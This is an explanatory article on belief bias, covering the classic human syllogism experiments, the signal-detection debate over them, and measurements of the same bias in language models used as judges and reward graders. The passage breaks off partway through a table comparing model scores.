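# Belief bias in language models that judge arguments

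## What is belief bias, and what does a language model do when it judges an argument?

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, when the question is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Psychologists have reported it in people since the 1920s. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often show it too. Developers and researchers now use them to grade essays, exam answers, proofs and the reasoning of other models. A grader with this bias might mark down an answer that is correct but sounds wrong.

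The standard test material is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, begin with this one:

> All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.

It sounds fine, and people regularly accept it. Now change one word:

> All flowers need water. Humans need water. Therefore, humans are flowers.

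Both arguments have the same form, so if the one about humans fails, the one about roses fails too. Many things need water without being flowers. Readers accept the rose version because its conclusion happens to be true, and those who already agree with a conclusion have little reason to check whether it follows from the premises.

An unbelievable conclusion can also make a valid argument seem invalid. If all mammals walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales walk. This argument has the same valid form as one that concludes robins have feathers because all birds have feathers and robins are birds. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks* (Braüner, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2024) compares the two and notes that people find the validity of the whale argument harder to detect.

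### Validity, soundness and plausibility

An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises don't have to be true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but a bad argument can have one too, as in the roses example.

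Plausibility, or believability, is how likely a statement seems given what the reader or model already takes to be true. Unlike validity and truth, it depends on who is judging. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) simplify this by counting a statement as plausible if it is true in the real world. This causes no problems for statements about dogs and cats, because everybody agrees about them.

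The simplification matters more for correct but counterintuitive answers. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so the whale argument and others like it are unsound. A surprising theorem, by contrast, has true premises and valid steps, and its conclusion only seems false. Experiments with syllogisms test whether a judge can set aside a correct belief. The practical worry is whether it can set aside a mistaken one, and the experimental results may not carry over to that case.

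Braüner and colleagues put the ideal of an unbiased judge into symbols. Write $valid(S)$ for the correct verdict on a syllogism $S$. It takes one input, the argument. A person's actual verdict, $believable(S, M)$, may also depend on $M$, the state of the world as that person understands it. A judge whose verdicts ignore context satisfies

$$believable(S, M_1) = believable(S, M_2)$$

for every argument and every pair of possible worlds. This is weaker than being right. A judge that gave the wrong verdict every single time would satisfy it too. Being right requires $believable(S, M) = valid(S)$.

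In ordinary writing, people leave premises out. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" has, on its surface, the form "x is F, therefore x is not G", which is invalid. Some logicians repair it by adding the unstated premise that all bachelors are unmarried. Someone grading an essay or a proof constantly makes repairs like this, and needs background knowledge to make them. So a grader can't ignore everything it believes.

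### The four combinations

Crossing validity with plausibility gives four kinds of argument. Bertolazzi and colleagues illustrate all four with nearly the same handful of words:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
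| **Invalid** | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

(The two valid examples need the assumption, which Bertolazzi and colleagues make explicit, that every category has at least one member. If there were no labradors, "all labradors are dogs" would be true in modern logic and nothing would follow about *some* dogs.)

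In the top-left and bottom-right cells, logic and belief give the same verdict. A judge that ignores the premises and answers "valid" only when it believes the conclusion would get every answer right in those cells, as would a flawless logician. The two differ only in the other cells, called the conflict cells, where the judge that ignores the premises gets every answer wrong. A biased judge is likely to accept the invalid argument that some dogs are canines and reject the valid argument that some dogs are cats.

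The agreement cells still have a job, because a low score on conflict items could just mean that the judge reasons badly about everything. Researchers therefore compare the two. In one test that Braüner and colleagues describe, each person judges four agreement items and four conflict items, and the bias score is the difference in correct answers, from −4 to 4. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a stricter rule that works on matched pairs: an answer counts as biased only if the person gets the conflict item wrong and its agreement twin right. Bertolazzi and colleagues make a similar comparison for language models and express it as a content effect score, on which 0 means no bias. (A content effect is any influence of subject matter on a judgment that should depend on form alone; belief bias is the best-known case.)

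The comparison can mislead if the cells are very unequal in size. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares 14 models on 82 agreement items and 78 conflict items, but only 38 of the 160 conclusions are believable. The other 122 are unbelievable or abstract. With those counts, a model that rejected every argument would score at least 51 percentage points higher on the agreement items than on the conflict items. It would appear to have a large belief bias even though it had none. Grouping abstract conclusions with unbelievable ones is also a problem, because nobody disbelieves an abstract conclusion.

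Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used the four-cell design with arguments about cigarettes and police dogs. They told people to assume that everything in the text was true, but people still accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, used those results to predict the same pattern in language models.

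### What a model judge is

A model judge is a language model used to score, compare, or accept or reject texts written by people or other models. A program puts the question, the answer and some instructions into a prompt, the model writes a reply, and the program extracts the verdict from the reply.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways to use a language model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and prints A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and prints a rating from 1 to 10. Either method can also give the judge a reference answer and instructions to mark against it.

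Giving the judge a reference answer makes a large difference. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 with a reference answer. When the prompt asked it to solve the problem itself and then compare both answers with its own, it failed in 6 of 20. GPT-4 is long out of date, so only the comparison between prompts still matters. Asking the judge to solve the problem first is sensible if it can solve it, but this makes the judge's own answer the key. If that answer is wrong and the candidate's is right, the procedure pushes the judge towards marking the candidate wrong.

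Model judges score benchmarks, filter training data and supply rewards in reinforcement learning. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) uses one judge model for all its benchmark results, and when four judge models graded a sample of 300 conversations, each pair disagreed on 10–22% of them. AlpaGasus and QuRating, both cited in *The Format is the Filter* (2026), use model ratings to choose which texts another model is trained on. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The training report *Thomson* (2026) describes using judges to score these answers for open-ended qualities that no program can check, such as how well a document follows drafting guidelines.

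A judge's verdict can enter training quite directly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out a common recipe in which the judge answers True or False for each item on a list of criteria, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the judge answered True on criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose "the conclusion follows from the evidence" carries 3 of 10 points. A judge that wrongly answers False because it dislikes the conclusion takes 0.3 off the reward, and training steers the model away from that answer. Reference answers matter here too. In *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents with a judge and a reference report, removing the reference left roughly half of the responses with scores close to the maximum.

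Belief bias concerns what a text claims, unlike several other biases studied in language models that judge text. Zheng and colleagues measured preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position in the prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines position bias in judges that use rubrics, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) investigates preferences for certain languages or for fluent prose.

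### Four questions for a judge

"Grade this" can mean at least four different things, and the whale argument shows how far apart they are.

*Is the argument valid?* Yes, and the plausibility of "whales walk" has no bearing on it. Bertolazzi and colleagues instruct models to answer "valid" if the conclusion logically follows from the premises, which is about as clear as a prompt can be. Even so, one of their alternative wordings asks the model to judge the "logical soundness" of the argument. By the definitions above the whale argument is not sound, so a model that took the word literally would have a good reason to reject it. (The same prompt goes on to ask for "valid" if the argument is logically correct, which limits the damage.)

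Plausibility is relevant when judging whether an answer is true, because a judge with no answer key has little to go on apart from the argument and what it already knows. Whales don't walk, so a reader who sees a valid argument that they do should conclude that at least one of its premises is false.

A language model may be asked to judge whether an answer matches an answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function of a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and correctness as agreement with the reference. If the reference answer is that whales walk, then "whales walk" counts as correct. The judge's parametric knowledge, meaning what the model takes to be true from its training, should play no part in the decision. This is reasonable because facts change after a model's training ends, accepted answers vary between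 regions, and some datasets contain counterfactual answers on purpose.

*Is the case well made?* Essays and debates are usually judged on this question, and the whale argument would do badly because its opening premise is false. A grader can consider how plausible the premises are, but should not count the plausibility of the conclusion separately, since that would reward people for agreeing with the grader. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, report that model judges do confuse agreement with quality when they rate persuasiveness.

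Real prompts often blend these questions. The single-answer prompt from Zheng and colleagues lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy concerns truth, depth and detail are closer to a well-made case, and validity isn't on the list. If a judge with that prompt gives a surprising answer 4 out of 10, you can't tell from the score alone whether the judge was biased or had reasonable doubts about a claim it couldn't check. Mathematics grading also mixes questions. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges score a student's solution against a reference answer and a rubric, a task where the validity and completeness of the steps matter as well as the final result.

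### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a response that should fail, and a false rejection when it fails one that should pass. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, define a separate rate for each error, as the share of bad responses that the judge accepts and the share of good responses that it rejects. They point out that "good" depends on what the designer wants. Accepting a right answer with flawed steps is correct if only the answer counts, but it is a false acceptance if the reasoning counts.

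Belief bias leads a judge to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions (false rejection) and to accept invalid arguments with believable ones (false acceptance). False rejection affects correct but surprising answers. In a pairwise comparison, a surprising correct answer can also lose because the judge overrates a familiar wrong one.

Belief bias is hard to detect from a judge's overall error rates. Gupta and Joshi cite one model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems, and another that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. These rates don't show which right answers each judge rejected. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 correct answers are counterintuitive and a judge rejects half of those 20. Those rejections add only one percentage point to its false rejection rate, even though the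 judge did no better than a coin flip on the counterintuitive answers.

False rejections can cluster on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge, working without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. But a hard problem doesn't necessarily have a counterintuitive answer, and a judge may reject a correct solution simply because it can't follow the reasoning.

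## What have experiments on people shown?

People, too, can reject a correct argument because they dislike its conclusion or because they lose track of the reasoning. Psychologists have spent decades trying to distinguish these two causes, and most of their work builds on three experiments that Evans and colleagues published in 1983.

### The 1983 experiments

Many of the earlier studies of belief bias were poor. Some used badly worded problems, and some found small effects but didn't test them statistically. Their results could also have come from people misreading the premises. People often read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A", and someone who does this can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. Knowledge of the subject prevents some of these misreadings, since nobody who reads that all dogs are animals concludes that all animals are dogs. So the subject of an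 argument could change people's answers by changing how they read the premises, even if they had no bias towards believable conclusions.

Evans and colleagues ruled this out by using only premises that mean the same thing in reverse. If no A are B, then no B are A, and if some A are B, then some B are A. Here is one pair of premises, with "cheap" in place of the original "inexpensive":

> No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap.

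It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. Everybody knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if the only addictive things in the world were expensive cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises makes the believable conclusion valid and the unbelievable one invalid. All four combinations of validity and believability therefore use the same few words. People who took no part in the experiments rated how believable the two conclusions were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the true one averaged 6.25 and the false one 2.81.

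The participants in the first experiment were 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic. Each judged four arguments, one of each kind, inside passages of about 80 words that read like newspaper articles. One passage about working dogs included the statement that no highly trained dogs are vicious and, a little later, that some police dogs are vicious. The instructions were to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Participants explained each answer aloud after giving it.

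The second experiment, with 64 people, checked whether the passages or the explanations were causing the effect. One group saw the bare premises, another thought aloud while working, and another explained nothing. The pattern was the same in every group. The third experiment gave 32 people eight problems each and stricter instructions, which said twice that "yes" was the right answer if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. This is how often people accepted each kind of argument:

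| Experiment | People | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| Average, weighted by number of people | 120 | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

Later writers often quote only the first row, which comes from the smallest experiment. Each person in it judged one argument of each kind, so the 92% acceptance rate for invalid arguments with believable conclusions means that 22 of 24 people accepted one. In the two larger experiments the rate was about two-thirds, which is still high for people who had just been told that only logic counted.

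Both the validity of an argument and the believability of its conclusion affected people's answers, but believability had the larger effect. On average, people accepted about 73% of the valid arguments and 41% of the invalid ones, compared with 80% of the arguments with believable conclusions and 33% of those with unbelievable ones.

The two effects also interact, meaning that the size of one depends on the other. A believable conclusion raised acceptance by about 30 percentage points for valid arguments and about 60 for invalid ones. (In the third experiment, this interaction narrowly missed statistical significance.) Validity raised acceptance by about 46 points when people disbelieved the conclusion and by less than 20 when they believed it. People seem to reason better about conclusions they don't believe, and for the next three decades most theories of belief bias tried to explain why.

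### Explanations of the interaction

Experiments give mixed support to the selective scrutiny account, which holds that people check an argument's logic only when they don't believe its conclusion. It is one of two accounts that Newstead, Pollard and colleagues set out and tested in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. If it is right, validity should make no difference to how often people accept arguments with believable conclusions. The first experiment fits this, with people accepting 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments. In the other two, they accepted the valid arguments 20 to 24 percentage points more often.

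The recordings of people thinking aloud also fit poorly with selective scrutiny. If people go back to the premises when they disbelieve a conclusion, they should mention the premises much more often when the conclusion is unbelievable. Evans and colleagues found that 43% of the recordings for believable conclusions mentioned the conclusion and neither premise, compared with 38% for unbelievable conclusions. They considered this difference too small to explain such a large interaction.

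The other account that Newstead and colleagues tested, misinterpreted necessity, is that people misunderstand what it takes for a conclusion to follow. The premises about cheap cigarettes neither prove nor rule out that some addictive things are not cigarettes. A conclusion that might be false given the premises doesn't follow from them, but someone who doesn't realize this may think the question is still open and answer it from their beliefs. The account predicts that belief has a large effect on invalid arguments of this kind and little or none on valid ones, where the premises prove the conclusion. It correctly predicts the direction of the interaction, but it doesn't obviously explain why people rejected 44% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

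Evans and colleagues also suggested that belief may have had more influence on the invalid, believable arguments simply because people felt more strongly about those conclusions. The believable conclusions scored close to the top of the rating scale, while the unbelievable ones averaged only about a point below the middle. The experiments couldn't separate this explanation from misinterpreted necessity.

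According to mental models theory, people picture a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true in it. To test the conclusion properly, they then have to look for other situations in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. For example, someone might argue that roses are flowers because flowers and roses both need water. People can easily picture roses among the flowers, and they stop there because the conclusion is true in that situation and also believable. When the conclusion is that humans are flowers, they keep looking and soon picture humans who need water but aren't flowers.

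This explains why people accept invalid arguments for believable conclusions, but not why they reject valid arguments for unbelievable ones, since a valid argument has no counterexamples to find. *Can any ostrich fly?* (Cherubini, Garnham and colleagues, 1998) describes a version of the theory in which belief can also change how people interpret the premises and filter the conclusions they reach. The filter could account for the rejections, but adding it makes the theory harder to refute.

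Another way to find out where belief acts is to give people only the premises and ask what follows. Oakhill and Johnson-Laird did this in 1985 in *The effects of belief on the spontaneous production of syllogistic conclusions*, and found that beliefs influenced the conclusions people produced. Morley, Evans and Handley, in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found belief bias when people evaluated conclusions but not when they produced their own. The second result suggests that much of the bias comes from working backwards from the conclusion. The recordings from 1983 are consistent with this. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, people who mentioned a premise before the conclusion went along with belief 54% of the time, compared with 73% for those who mentioned only the conclusion.

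Selective processing theory, which Evans and other colleagues proposed in 2001, combines these ideas. As *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) summarizes it, people start with the conclusion and look for support if they believe it, or for a counterexample if they don't. The direction of the search matters little when the argument is valid, because there is no counterexample to find. An invalid argument usually has one, but people find it only if they look for it.

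Dual-process theories explain belief bias as a competition between a quick response from belief and a slower, more effortful response from logic. In one version, the quick response comes first and logic sometimes corrects it. This fits Evans and Curtis-Holmes's finding that people show more belief bias when they have to answer rapidly. In another version, both processes start together, and people notice when logic and belief disagree and then need time to resolve the conflict. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues for this version using the time people spend inspecting problems. Trippas, Thompson and Handley, in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, compared the two versions in two experiments and also favoured the second.

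Some evidence suggests that logic and belief compete within each person, rather than the population dividing into logical people and biased ones. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues gave everyone two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 people who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. A person's answer to one argument therefore barely helped predict their answer to the other.

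### Signal detection theory

All these explanations are based on the assumption that people are better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable. The evidence for this came from subtracting percentages, and signal detection theory shows how that method can mislead.

Suppose every argument strikes a person as more or less strong. Valid arguments tend to seem stronger than invalid ones, but strength varies enough within each kind that the two form overlapping bell curves along a scale of strength. The person picks a point on the scale, called the decision criterion, and accepts every argument above it. Because the curves overlap, no criterion avoids all errors, and raising it to reject more invalid arguments also means rejecting more valid ones.

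The data consist of two rates. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of valid arguments that the person accepts. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of invalid arguments that the person accepts. (So $F$ is the rate of false acceptance, and $1-H$ the rate of false rejection.) The function $z$ turns each rate into a distance on the strength scale, measured in standard deviations: $z(0.50)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. Then

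$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones at all. The criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks is $c$. It is 0 for someone with no leaning either way, negative for someone who accepts arguments readily, and positive for someone who demands more before accepting them.

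With a neutral criterion, a person whose $d'$ is fixed at 1 accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the criterion drops by one standard deviation, the rates become 93% and 69%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. The person has only become more willing to say "valid", but anyone who subtracts the percentages will conclude that their reasoning has got worse. The gap shrinks because the hit rate was already closer to 100% and had less room to rise than the false-alarm rate.

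If people use a lower criterion for believable conclusions, this alone could produce an interaction like the one from 1983. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, reprint typical results from an experiment by Dube, Rotello and Heit:

| | $H$ | $F$ | $H - F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

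The subtraction suggests much better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions. On $d'$ the advantage is modest, and the clearest difference is in the criterion.

The 1983 rates, averaged over the three experiments, give a $d'$ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, so by these formulas a change of criterion can't fully explain the results. But the formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and they can give misleading values when the rates pool the answers of many different people. Both issues became important in the dispute that followed.

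Rotello and Heit point out a related problem with comparing accuracy on agreement items and conflict items. Write $B$ for believable and $U$ for unbelievable. With equal numbers of each kind of argument, a little algebra gives

$$A_{agree} - A_{conflict} = \frac{H_B + F_B}{2} - \frac{H_U + F_U}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which people answer "valid" when the conclusion is believable minus the rate when it is unbelievable. In the experiment above, people were right on 77% of agreement items and 54% of conflict items, and the whole difference reflects how much more often they accepted believable conclusions. The comparison is a fair measure of how much belief sways people's answers, but it can't show whether belief makes them worse at logic.

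Dube and colleagues produced what looks like a large belief bias using abstract arguments, whose content is neither believable nor unbelievable. They gave two groups the same problems, half of them valid, but told one group that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. The first group said "valid" more often. If you treat the first group's answers as judgments of believable conclusions and the second group's as judgments of unbelievable ones, accuracy is 74% on "agreement" items, where validity and believability match, and 44% on "conflict" items, where they don't.

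### Worse reasoning, or readier acceptance?

Dube, Rotello and Heit made the case against the older theories in 2010. They asked people to rate their confidence in each answer, which let them estimate $H$ and $F$ at several criteria. Both rates are low if we count only the arguments that a person is certain are valid, and they rise as we include less certain judgments. Plotting $H$ against $F$ at each criterion gives a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. If people reason equally well about two kinds of argument, the points for both lie on the same curve. Otherwise, the kind they reason about better has the higher curve.

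The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve, with the believable ones further along it. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief changes people's willingness to say "valid" but doesn't affect their reasoning. If so, the effect that theories had tried to explain for thirty years was an artifact of subtracting percentages.

In a 2011 reply, Klauer and Kellen preferred a model with no continuous scale of strength, in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. Belief can affect both the detecting and the guessing. They reanalysed old and new data and argued that when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as in most experiments, the points fall on a straight line rather than a curve. If the points do fall on a line, subtraction is much less misleading. They also argued that the results of Dube and colleagues were consistent with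 misinterpreted necessity, and that belief bias is more than a change in willingness.

In new experiments reported in *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. The effect also depended on ability and time, appearing in more able people who could take as long as they liked.

In another design, people see two arguments and have to pick the valid one. A general tendency to say "valid" doesn't help them, because they must choose one argument and reject the other. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014) at first found no belief bias with this method. When they changed the display so that people could view only one set of premises at a time, they found the bias, and they found it again in two further experiments. Apparently people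 reason differently when they can compare two arguments side by side.

The largest analysis so far, by Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, covers 22 studies and 993 people. It accounts for differences between people and between problems, which earlier ROC analyses had mostly averaged away. Averaging can make $d'$ too low. For example, two people may both have a $d'$ of 1, though one is cautious and accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, while the other is lenient and accepts 84% and 50%. Calculating $d'$ from their average rates gives 0.76.

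When the model included these differences, discriminability was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely, and a Bayesian test favoured no difference by a factor of about 7. So Dube and colleagues seem to have been right that, on average, belief doesn't impair people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments.

Trippas and colleagues also used their analysis to defend the simple formula for $d'$. Dube and colleagues had rejected it because the bell curve for valid arguments seemed wider than the one for invalid arguments. Trippas and colleagues found a clear difference in width (for unbelievable conclusions) only when they pooled people's answers. They then tested whether the curves are equally wide in a new experiment on 125 people. If they are, finding one valid argument among several invalid ones should be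 as hard as finding one invalid argument among several valid ones. With two arguments to choose from, people were right 64% of the time when looking for the valid one and 60% when looking for the invalid one. With three, they were right 43% of the time in both tasks.

In one of the 22 studies, an average of no difference apparently hid opposite effects in different people. The 182 participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, how long do 5 workers need to make 5 widgets? The tempting answer is 5 days, but the right answer is 100. The 111 people who solved at least one puzzle had a $d'$ of 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones, so they reasoned better when they disbelieved the conclusion, much as the older theories predict. The 71 who solved none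 scored 0.55 and 0.49, a small difference in the other direction that may not be a real one. An older theory by Guyote and Sternberg does predict worse reasoning about unbelievable conclusions. Their reasoning was that unbelievable material is harder to hold in mind. Trippas and colleagues suggest that different theories may be true of different people, though they call the results far from clear cut.

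Even where discriminability stays the same, belief may not be changing people's willingness to accept an argument. People might demand more of an argument when they doubt its conclusion, which would move only the criterion. Or they might apply the same standard throughout but find arguments for believable conclusions stronger, whether those arguments are good or bad, which would move both bell curves but not the criterion. The standard model can't distinguish these explanations, because $H$ and $F$ depend only on where the criterion lies relative to the curves. Trippas and colleagues therefore decline to call belief bias a response bias.

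Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate the two possibilities by showing one group only believable conclusions and another group only unbelievable ones. They put a nonsense word in the premises ("some krabbers are beers") so that people would have no opinion about whether the premises were true. They reasoned that if belief makes arguments seem stronger, each group should set its criterion to suit the arguments it sees, and the two groups should have the same hit and false-alarm rates. Instead, the believable group accepted 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, while the unbelievable group accepted 75% and 34%. Fitting their model, which also uses confidence ratings, showed a difference in criterion and none in discriminability. The journal version, *Belief bias is response bias* (2019), states this conclusion in its title.

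The experiment leaves both points open to doubt. The simple formula gives a $d'$ of 0.71 for the believable group and 1.09 for the unbelievable group, so the finding of equal discriminability depends on the more elaborate model. The argument about the criterion holds only if people adjust their standard to the arguments they are judging. Before the experiment, everyone judged the same kind of practice problems, two valid and two invalid, with letters in place of real subjects. Both groups could have taken their standard from those problems and kept it. Believable arguments would then have seemed stronger by that standard, and the acceptance rates would have differed as they did.

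## How strongly do language models confuse believable with valid?

Much of the research on belief bias in language models repeats experiments first done on people. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), the preprint of their 2024 paper, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same new problems to people and to models including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when validity and believability agreed. The main error for both was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. For most of them, the logic had more effect on the answer when the conclusion was unbelievable.

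Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 were exceptions because they judged arguments more by content than by validity. Larger models were more accurate overall but not reliably less biased, and showing models a few solved examples didn't remove the bias.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried an easier task, in which models had to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The logical completion is that seas are smaller than puddles, even though it is tempting to answer that seas are bigger. Both people and models did well, and content made no detectable difference to their accuracy. But the models were less confident when the right answer contradicted common knowledge. This difference in confidence isn't visible in a yes-or-no verdict, but it might affect the result when a model judge gives a score from 1 to 10.

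*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024), by Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, used multiple-choice questions instead. Given both plausible and implausible conclusions, the models tended to choose the plausible ones, whether or not those followed from the premises.

### The content effect score

In 2025, Bertolazzi and colleagues turned that multiple-choice material into a yes-or-no test. It covers all 64 ways of combining two syllogistic premises, 27 of which have a valid conclusion. The words come from ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each combination appears with a plausible conclusion and with an implausible one, which makes 1,280 syllogisms in all. Ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families judged 384 of them, at first answering only "valid" or "invalid", without written reasoning.

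To measure the bias, let $A$ be a model's accuracy on one of the four kinds of argument. Then

$$\Delta_{valid} = A(\text{valid, plausible}) - A(\text{valid, implausible})$$

$$\Delta_{invalid} = A(\text{invalid, implausible}) - A(\text{invalid, plausible})$$

$$CE = \frac{\Delta_{valid} + \Delta_{invalid}}{2}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the advantage a model gets when plausibility points to the right answer. For Qwen3-14B, the numbers are

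$$\Delta_{valid} = 97.33 - 60.92 = 36.41, \qquad \Delta_{invalid} = 97.06 - 90.83 = 6.23$$

On average across valid and invalid arguments, a plausible conclusion makes this model 21.3 percentage points more likely to answer "valid", so CE is 0.213.

CE gives all four cells equal weight, so it doesn't matter if one contains more arguments than another. A model can have a low CE and still judge arguments badly. One that calls every argument valid has a CE of 0, and so does one that flips a coin. When Lampinen and colleagues took whichever answer had the higher raw probability, several of their models called everything valid.

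About 85% of Qwen3-14B's score comes from valid arguments. The model rejected 34 of 87 valid arguments with implausible conclusions, but only 2 of 75 with plausible ones. It accepted 11 of 120 invalid arguments with plausible conclusions and 3 of 102 with implausible ones. So 34 of its 50 errors were rejections of valid arguments with implausible conclusions, the kind of error that would lead it to reject a correct but counterintuitive answer.

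Applying the signal detection formulas to the same cells gives:

| Conclusion | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.97 | 0.09 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| Implausible | 0.61 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Qwen3-14B is much less likely to answer "valid" when the conclusion is implausible. As with people, the formulas can't show whether it applies a stricter standard or rates the arguments as weaker. It also gets worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. This fall in $d'$ is less certain than the first result, because it depends on cells with only two or three errors. If the model had rejected two more of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions, $d'$ for plausible conclusions would have been 2.9 instead of 3.3.

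On average, people are no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they disbelieve the conclusion, and belief sways them more on invalid arguments than on valid ones. For Qwen3-14B, plausibility makes a 36-point difference on valid arguments and only a 6-point difference on invalid ones. The model's typical error is to reject a valid argument because the conclusion sounds wrong, whereas people typically err by accepting an invalid one because the conclusion sounds right.

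The four-cell design, however, can't show whether Qwen3-14B objected to false conclusions or to false premises, because a valid argument with a false conclusion also has at least one false premise. The model may have objected to the premise "all canines are cats" and not to the conclusion that some dogs are cats, in which case it was confusing validity with soundness. A judge that objected only to false premises would have no reason to reject a surprising theorem whose premises are true.

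### Ten models compared

The other nine models show the same lopsided pattern to varying degrees. The table's four middle columns show the percentage of arguments each model judged correctly without written reasoning, and the last column shows CE when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

| Model | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | CE | CE with reasoning |
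|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 28.7 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 0.418 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.0 | 32.2 | 86.7 | 99.0 | 0.361 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 0.348 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.3 | 64.4 | 77.5 | 87.3 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7 | 70.1 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 0.218 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 0.213 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
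| Gemma3-4B | 100.0 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 83.3 | 0.213 | 0.104 |
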